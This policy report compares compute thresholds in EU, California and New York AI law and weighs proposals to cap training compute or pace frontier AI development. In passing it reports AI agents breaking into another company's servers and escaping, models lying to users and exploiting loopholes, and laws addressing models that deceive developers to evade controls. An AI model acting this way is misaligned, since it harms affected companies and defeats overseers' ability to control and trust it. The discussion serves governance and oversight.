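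Testing every model for dangerous capabilities instead of using compute thresholds would be difficult, mainly because somebody has to decide which models to test thoroughly, and thorough testing is slow and expensive. It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one. And if developers could learn only from the final tests whether a law applied to them, they could not plan for compliance. These are good reasons to keep capability tests for the second stage, but weaker reasons to make compute the only way into the first. The EU has provided another way in.

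### How the EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider (a developer that puts a model on the market) must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and compute is used mostly to decide which providers are in this upper tier.

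The Act defines systemic risk by reference to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the total compute used to train a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has such capabilities. A legal presumption settles a question until someone proves otherwise, and here the burden of proof falls on the provider. The process runs as follows:

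1. The provider works out that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it, and notifies the European Commission within two weeks.
2. The provider may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. A company whose expensive training run went badly, for example, might argue that the result is far behind the frontier.
3. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

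The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and quantity of the data, and the number of users. This power lets the Act cover models that the compute threshold misses, but it depends on officials noticing them, whereas the threshold requires providers to notify the Commission themselves.

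Heim and Koessler interpret the definition of high-impact capabilities as moving with the frontier, which would oblige the Commission to keep adjusting the threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. An open license does not exempt a model with systemic risk from any of these duties.

### The Code of Practice and the first months of enforcement

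The Act requires providers to assess and reduce risks but doesn't explain how. Independent experts supplied much of the detail in a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and following it gives a company a recognized way to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't follow it must still comply and have to demonstrate this by other means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

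Under the safety chapter, each provider writes a Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one part of it, Commitment 8, which requires a company to state who oversees risk, who owns each risk, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This resembles the four layers in the White House accord of September 2026, except that European officials can demand to see the arrangements. Even so, companies still needed help understanding the commitment more than a year after the Code was published, so the Commission released this guide in late October 2026.

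The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

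The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A team that small could not examine hundreds of models in depth, which is a practical reason for a filter. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that officials should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

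Within the first month, on August 29, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. One group covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and it can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

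In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which stresses that a request for information does not establish a violation. Arab48 says the 30-odd companies are answering questions about safety, while Mondaq says the questions are about training data, so it is unclear how many companies the Commission has questioned about safety. These requests already go beyond what any official could have demanded under the White House pledges, but it is not yet clear whether the Commission will order a company to change a model.

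### California's SB 53

California adopted its law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. For example, a model pretrained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the threshold, but reinforcement learning that added 5% would bring the total to 1.008 × 10^26, and the law would apply. The law would not cover this model if it counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler advise.

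SB 53 has a second test, based on revenue. Any company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic information about each new frontier model it releases, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only these companies must publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

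The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties even as compute gets cheaper. It could also exempt a new laboratory that raises billions of dollars from investors and trains a frontier model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, that laboratory would not have to publish a safety framework, although its model could be just as dangerous as one from an established company.

The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Unlike the 2023 White House commitments on testing, the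 law's duties extend to models that a company uses only internally.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in 2026, but injured nobody and did much less than a billion dollars of damage, its developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

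In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note that earlier drafts set a lower bar for reporting, and warn that the final law's higher bar could leave governments with less information for dealing with future harms. Before passing the bill, lawmakers also removed a requirement for outside audits. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue is $1.5 billion.

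### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the changes adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and aligned other definitions with California's. Most of the rules on frameworks and public reports also match, but New York is stricter in several other respects.

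| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration of large developers | Not required | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
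| Adding new reporting duties | Needs a new law | State office can do so by regulation |

The registration rule is the closest thing to a license in any of these laws. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement naming its major owners and paid its share of the office's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Developers that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day. But the office does not judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement.

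New York has also started building the staff to enforce its law. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and launched an evaluation center at Binghamton University, which will help review companies' safety frameworks. California's law does not provide for a comparable outside review. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent audits.

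### Who writes the safety rules

These laws combine a compute threshold with the approach of voluntary safety frameworks. The threshold, along with the revenue test in the two states, determines which companies are covered. Each covered company then writes much of the standard it has to meet.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards follow from its tests, how it secures unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law leaves the substance to the company, so two companies could set very different capability thresholds for help with biological weapons and both comply. But a company must follow the framework it publishes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier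 AI framework".

Legislators in both states found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. The laws therefore turn that practice into a duty. A large developer must now have a framework and may not misrepresent how it is following it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

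To act against a company that broke its White House pledge, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the company had deceived consumers. New York's attorney general needs to show only that a company did not follow its own document, which solves part of the enforcement problem. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests another route: courts could treat the 2023 pledges as evidence of a duty of care and consider training compute when deciding how much security a developer owed. That would require a lawsuit, probably after someone had been harmed.

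A drawback of the hybrid design is that a company takes on more legal risk by making a detailed promise than a vague one, which gives its lawyers a reason to remove deadlines and numbers from its framework. A company can also weaken a safeguard it finds too expensive, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Publicity may discourage this, but neither state law gives officials a general power to reject a revised framework for being too weak.

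Europe gives officials more control over the second stage. Providers still write their own frameworks, but the Code gives more guidance on what to include, and the Commission can evaluate a model and order changes if it thinks the provider has not done enough. This is closer to the approach of Heim and Koessler, who wanted tests of the model to determine its safeguards and expected the codes of practice to specify which results required which measures. In California, the company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how to respond.

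### SB 1047 and the objection to size

California's legislature had earlier passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute also cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million would have paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was the stricter one. As compute became cheaper, the effective threshold would have risen without any action by lawmakers, because $100 million would have bought more operations.

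Singer and Phillips-Robins report that critics of SB 1047 objected to new liability for harms caused by AI, a requirement to build in a shutdown mechanism, and a duty on cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller and specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

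A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but changed the duties considerably. After the veto, he had convened a group of experts whose report recommended transparency. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill that followed as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

This position could be reasonable under Heim and Koessler's principle, because a crude measure does less damage when it triggers only modest duties. A company with a harmless model loses little by publishing a report. But lighter duties don't address the other half of Newsom's complaint, since a small but dangerous model is still outside SB 53, as it was outside SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

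SB 1047 would also have made the threshold easier to change by creating a state body with the power to update the definition of a covered model. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the law requires this review because more efficient methods could produce more capable, and riskier, models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

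### How many developers the thresholds cover

Parts of the AI industry lobbied hard against these laws, and a common objection is that they burden innovation. How strong that objection is depends on how many developers the laws reach, and the available figures suggest very few. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found that no company had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. One model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25, and outside estimates put a few others above that level, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins cited estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though they expected other major laboratories to follow soon.

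The number of models covered rises quickly at lower thresholds. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had done so by the time the paper was written. A law that imposed systemic-risk duties at that level would affect many companies that have never come near the frontier. The Commission uses 10^23 only as a guide to which models are general-purpose, and the duties in that tier mainly concern documentation and copyright. Mondaq's count of more than 30 companies that received requests about training data refers to this lower tier.

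For companies above the higher thresholds, writing a framework costs little compared with developing the model. OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 had cost much more than $100 million to develop, and researchers have estimated that Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million. In California and New York, the main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A duty to delay a release or retrain a model could cost far more than writing a framework, but neither state imposes one on the basis of compute.

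The objection is stronger in Europe because the AI Act has no revenue test for systemic risk, its threshold is ten times lower, and cheaper compute will bring more developers above that threshold of 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission raises it. Overlapping rules burden even large companies. From January 2027, a developer that has an incident covered by both state laws will have 72 hours to report it in New York and 15 days in California. Both states can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but none exists.

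Nobody has yet published an official count of the developers these laws cover, but New York's RAISE Act requires the state office to maintain a public list of the large frontier developers that have registered.

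## The case for capping the compute used to develop AI

None of the compute thresholds in European and American law would stop a company from training a model with 10^28 FLOP. Supporters of a compute cap want a legal limit that would prevent such training, because they think AI could escape human control and that tests can reveal this danger only after a model exists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has made the most detailed case for a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), presents a draft treaty and the reasoning behind it.

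### The argument and who rejects which part

The argument has five premises:

1. AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, called superintelligence, could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and developers may build it soon.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem), and developers are not on track to solve this first.
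3. Competition pushes every developer forward, so no company will stop alone for long.
4. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system, so the limit has to apply before training.
5. Progress in AI depends on huge amounts of compute, which is the input that a state can most easily restrict.

If all five claims are true, governments should set a binding limit on compute well below the dangerous range and keep it until someone has solved alignment.

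The case for a cap doesn't require extinction to be likely. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and they argue that regulators in fields such as nuclear power act on risks hundreds of times smaller. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about an event with no precedent, so they can't be checked the way aircraft failure rates can. Trump, by contrast, called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

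Scher and colleagues argue that alignment is hard because developers don't write a model's behavior line by line. Training sets billions of numbers that nobody can read well enough to explain a particular choice or adjust a goal by hand. Models also exploit loopholes and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. The incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, support this argument, though they are better evidence about today's models than about how hard it would be to align a superintelligence. Optimists reply that AI could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem, more capable ones would be riskier to build, and in either case people would be relying on research by systems they had not yet learned to trust.

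Few people dispute that competition pushes developers to keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but each one does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A company can stop alone for a while, though, as OpenAI did when it paused its own training after its agents escaped in July. Many opponents of a cap accept that there is a race and conclude that the United States has to beat China.

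Compute is easier to limit than data or algorithms because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that only a few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Skeptics answer that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to ability as methods improve, which is the hardest objection to any fixed limit.

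### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324 and lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signers.

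The letter asks that governments be able to slow AI development if necessary, though people sometimes cite it as a call to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed. The letter sets no limit and no date. OpenAI supported it in similar terms, writing that AI might "at some point in the future" advance so fast that the world would need to pace it (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

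The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also prefers a conditional approach. Two of its researchers and their coauthors agree in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) that evidence points to rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. The institute proposes that experts first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications or making AI safer.

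MIRI argues against waiting to impose a cap, since the right moment may be impossible to recognize. Waiting also makes control harder, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, a state must control who runs it and for what, as well as controlling training. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, some of them perhaps secret.

### A ceiling on single training runs

The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance and could use only methods on an approved list, while smaller runs would have no oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of a finished model, including any model that already existed when the treaty took effect.

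The main limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a developer with a model of 100 billion parameters could use no more than about 1.7 trillion tokens:

10^24 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12

That is roughly a ninth of the 15 trillion tokens in the smaller example at the start of this report. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so developers could not lawfully have trained either. People could keep using both, because the draft allows existing models to run. It also lets officials exempt larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

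Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the current frontier because better methods will get more out of the same compute by the time any treaty takes effect. They note that earlier arms control agreements also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons.

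The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would take about a week to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A small laboratory could therefore break the approval rule without much trouble, but it could not realistically carry out a banned run.

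Before MIRI's proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

Capping the size of single training runs leaves a large gap, because companies learn a great deal from small experiments. A company with a million H100s running at half speed could complete more than 4,000 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP every day, and the training limits in the draft would not restrict any of them. MIRI therefore adds a second, more intrusive measure, a ban on research that advances AI toward superintelligence.

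A limit on training alone would also not restrict the use of existing models. A company could not build a larger model, but it could run its current ones around the clock to search for better methods. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that limits on training would no longer be enough once AI could substantially automate its own development. That point may be close, given how much METR found AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

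### Limits on how a company divides its compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a different approach in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues propose regulating the share of its chips a company may use for each purpose. They offer four options, which they describe as tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers. A less drastic rule would require, for example, that at least 70% of compute go to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that the company publishes. Alternatively, companies could be limited to older models in their own AI research. The most ambitious option would have independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and would cap that risk at a level such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed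 at that level for a year would create a total risk of about 11%, roughly the chance of extinction that MIRI considers unacceptable. Lifland and colleagues think this option would be the best if governments did it well, but they doubt that governments are ready.

Suppose a company with 1 million chips has to meet the two minimums. It must use 700,000 chips to answer customers' requests and 250,000 for published safety work:

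1,000,000 − 700,000 − 250,000 = 50,000 chips

Those 50,000 chips, 5% of the total, have to cover everything else, including pretraining the next model, reinforcement learning, experiments with new methods, and the AI agents that write code for the company's researchers. If the company had previously used half its chips for this work, it would now have a tenth as many for it.

The two minimums cover reinforcement learning and small experiments because they apply to chips, whatever the chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its compute generating attempts at tasks, which is technically inference. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but a ceiling that counted only pretraining would miss it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that the effects of growing inference compute depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or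 to train further models internally. Under the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, answering a customer counts toward the 70%, while the same kind of computation by the same model for the company's own capability research comes out of the remaining 5%.

The two minimums slow development but don't stop it. At half their rated speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 47 days, and a million could complete it in a little over two days. The company could still train a very large model, but its other capability work would have to wait until the run finished.

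The minimums are also percentages, so a company that doubled its stock of chips would have 100,000 for capability research instead of 50,000. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure what frontier models can do and adjust the minimums as it learns.

To enforce the safety minimum, auditors would check only whether the company had published all the code and results from its safety work, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research, which is often impossible because a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. A company that used its safety compute to find a better training method would have to share the method with its competitors. This removes much of the motive to cheat, but some useful methods would still be published, and every developer in the world would then have them.

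### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the bill on September 23. It combines a permanent ban based on AI capabilities with a temporary pause based on compute.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence, but the sponsors changed its definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, defined it partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By September 23, they had changed this to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Under the later definition, matching human performance would no longer be enough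 for a system to count as superintelligence.

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Union uses the same threshold, but the bill would make developers stop there. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

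The most contested part of the bill would ban anyone from developing, funding, deploying or even possessing a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. By that description, the bill would outlaw products that companies already sell. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but Reason's reading is hard to answer without a narrower definition of "automate".

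Some AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, declined to endorse it and asked for "a more measured approach". Lawmakers in Britain are considering a similar ban, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

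In December 2026 the bill was still in committee in both chambers. Landes reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. It would first need to define that term, which the present bill uses once without defining.

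### Lost benefits

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

Supporters of a cap answer that people would keep the AI they already have. Under the AI Futures Project's two minimums, customers might even get more of it, because companies would have to find outside uses for 70% of their chips and would probably cut prices to do so. But Castro's point is about better models, and cheaper access to current ones wouldn't replace discoveries that require a better one. Scher and colleagues concede this and list the lost benefits among their treaty's drawbacks. They still favor the treaty because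 they consider a race toward superintelligence even riskier. Whether readers agree will probably depend on how likely they think the danger is.

### Unused hardware and a sudden jump

If factories keep making chips during a cap and researchers keep improving their methods, developers could make a very large jump when the cap ends. If a two-year cap froze training compute while the supply of chips kept pace with the earlier fourfold yearly growth, developers could then use 16 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Over two years, that would make the jump nine times larger, equivalent to 144 times as much compute. The real figure should be lower because a cap would probably reduce demand for chips, but people would still have to deal with several years of progress in a few months.

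The two minimums are especially vulnerable to this problem because they leave every chip in working order. If the rule lapsed, the company with a million chips could move 950,000 of them back to capability research, which would then have 20 times as many chips as the day before.

A government could lift the limit in small steps, which Lifland and colleagues' plan to adjust the minimums would allow. But gradual steps work only if the cap ends on schedule, and a new president or a broken treaty could end it suddenly. Scher and colleagues discuss the more drastic solution of decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to keep today's AI available, and they rely on inspections and enforcement instead. Another option is to limit new hardware. A bill Sanders introduced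 in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards, which would slow the buildup but leave existing chips in place.

### Abuse of state power

A government that can decide who trains AI can favor its friends, punish critics and keep the best systems for itself. The MIRI draft would also provide for tracking researchers and restricting what they may study. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because otherwise one to ten people at a private company might control an aligned superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research. This comparison is limited, because far more people use AI, and for far more purposes, than ever worked with enriched uranium.

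How much officials could abuse a cap depends on how much it leaves to their judgment. A fixed limit in FLOP or a fixed percentage of chips gives them little room, since a company either exceeds it or doesn't. Officials have much more room if they must approve each system before release or judge whether a company's risk is acceptable. Lifland and colleagues likewise consider their own preferred option less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence" than the simpler ones. Trump has said that the only guardrails AI needs are those of a "STRONG AND SMART" president, so people who want a cap should consider how an administration with that view would use it.

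A related worry is that a president might impose a cap without Congress. Lifland and colleagues claim that the US government could require pacing now, with almost no preparation. One reader replied in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog that no federal statute mentions how companies divide their compute, and that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, not less. This objection is a good one, because Biden's 2023 order used that law only to demand information, and ordering a company not to use most of its chips for capability research would go much further.

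### Pressure to find methods that need less compute

Any cap on compute rewards developers for using their allowed compute more efficiently. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 10^24 in a little over four years, and MIRI's main limit would no longer prevent it. A single discovery can also match several quarters of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A cap might speed up the search for such methods, since the company that found the next one would gain far more from it than it would without a cap.

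MIRI proposes banning some research, a step it calls "normally a bad idea", because if methods kept improving, the limit would have to keep falling until ordinary home computers were powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those. The AI Futures Project's minimums are a milder response. Testing a new method takes compute, so a company with only 5% of its chips left for capability work can test fewer ideas. But the minimums wouldn't slow a researcher at a university, or at a company in another country, who needs only a few dozen chips to show that a good idea works.

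## The case for voluntary and flexible frameworks

Supporters of voluntary frameworks worry that governments will pass laws based on a mistaken understanding of the technology, and that those laws will be hard to change. They would rather have companies write safety rules, publish them and revise them as models change, at least until lawmakers know which rules work. Supporters of a compute cap, by contrast, worry that governments will act too late.

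### Why a law can come too early

Regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated tradeoffs, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can rarely foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, applies both ideas to AI in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers.

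The companies' own documents give this argument some support. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) revised a version published 16 months earlier, in December 2023. It dropped persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks, moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier and split "model autonomy" into three separate risks. If Congress had copied the first version into law, companies would have had to keep testing for categories that OpenAI soon abandoned.

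But a company can also drop a risk category because it is inconvenient. The European Union evidently saw persuasion differently, since its Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets European and Californian rules, has a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

Companies also know their own systems best and can act on what they learn within hours. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff spent a few days testing Astra, an unreleased model, and concluded one night that it might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human help. By the next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A government official would have had to learn of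 the results before acting. But knowing a system well doesn't give a company a reason to be candid about it, so most serious proposals for self-regulation include outside auditors.

Companies can agree on voluntary commitments faster than governments can pass and enforce laws. The six signatories of the September 2026 White House accord agreed on it about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until three years after the first White House pledge. However, the companies could agree on the accord so quickly partly because its 308 words leave so much open.

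Finally, companies can try out a practice before lawmakers require it. This argument has the best evidence behind it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Because companies were already following the practice, legislators knew it was feasible to require it. The argument does imply that voluntary frameworks are a step toward law, so a company that defends them as experiments can't easily object when a legislature adopts the practices that worked.

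### The race to the top

Competition normally gives companies a reason to cut corners on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that it can also give them a reason to act more responsibly. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company adopts a responsible practice, shows that it is affordable, and makes its rivals look worse until they copy it. He does not use the term to mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

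Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many chose it because of a particular practice. Amodei asks each of them to describe that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes create the same pressure. Safety techniques spread more directly, because anyone can use a method once a company publishes it.

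Amodei runs the company that benefits from this account, and his evidence is mostly his own recollection. But rival companies' documents offer some support, because they show competitors reading and borrowing from each other. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

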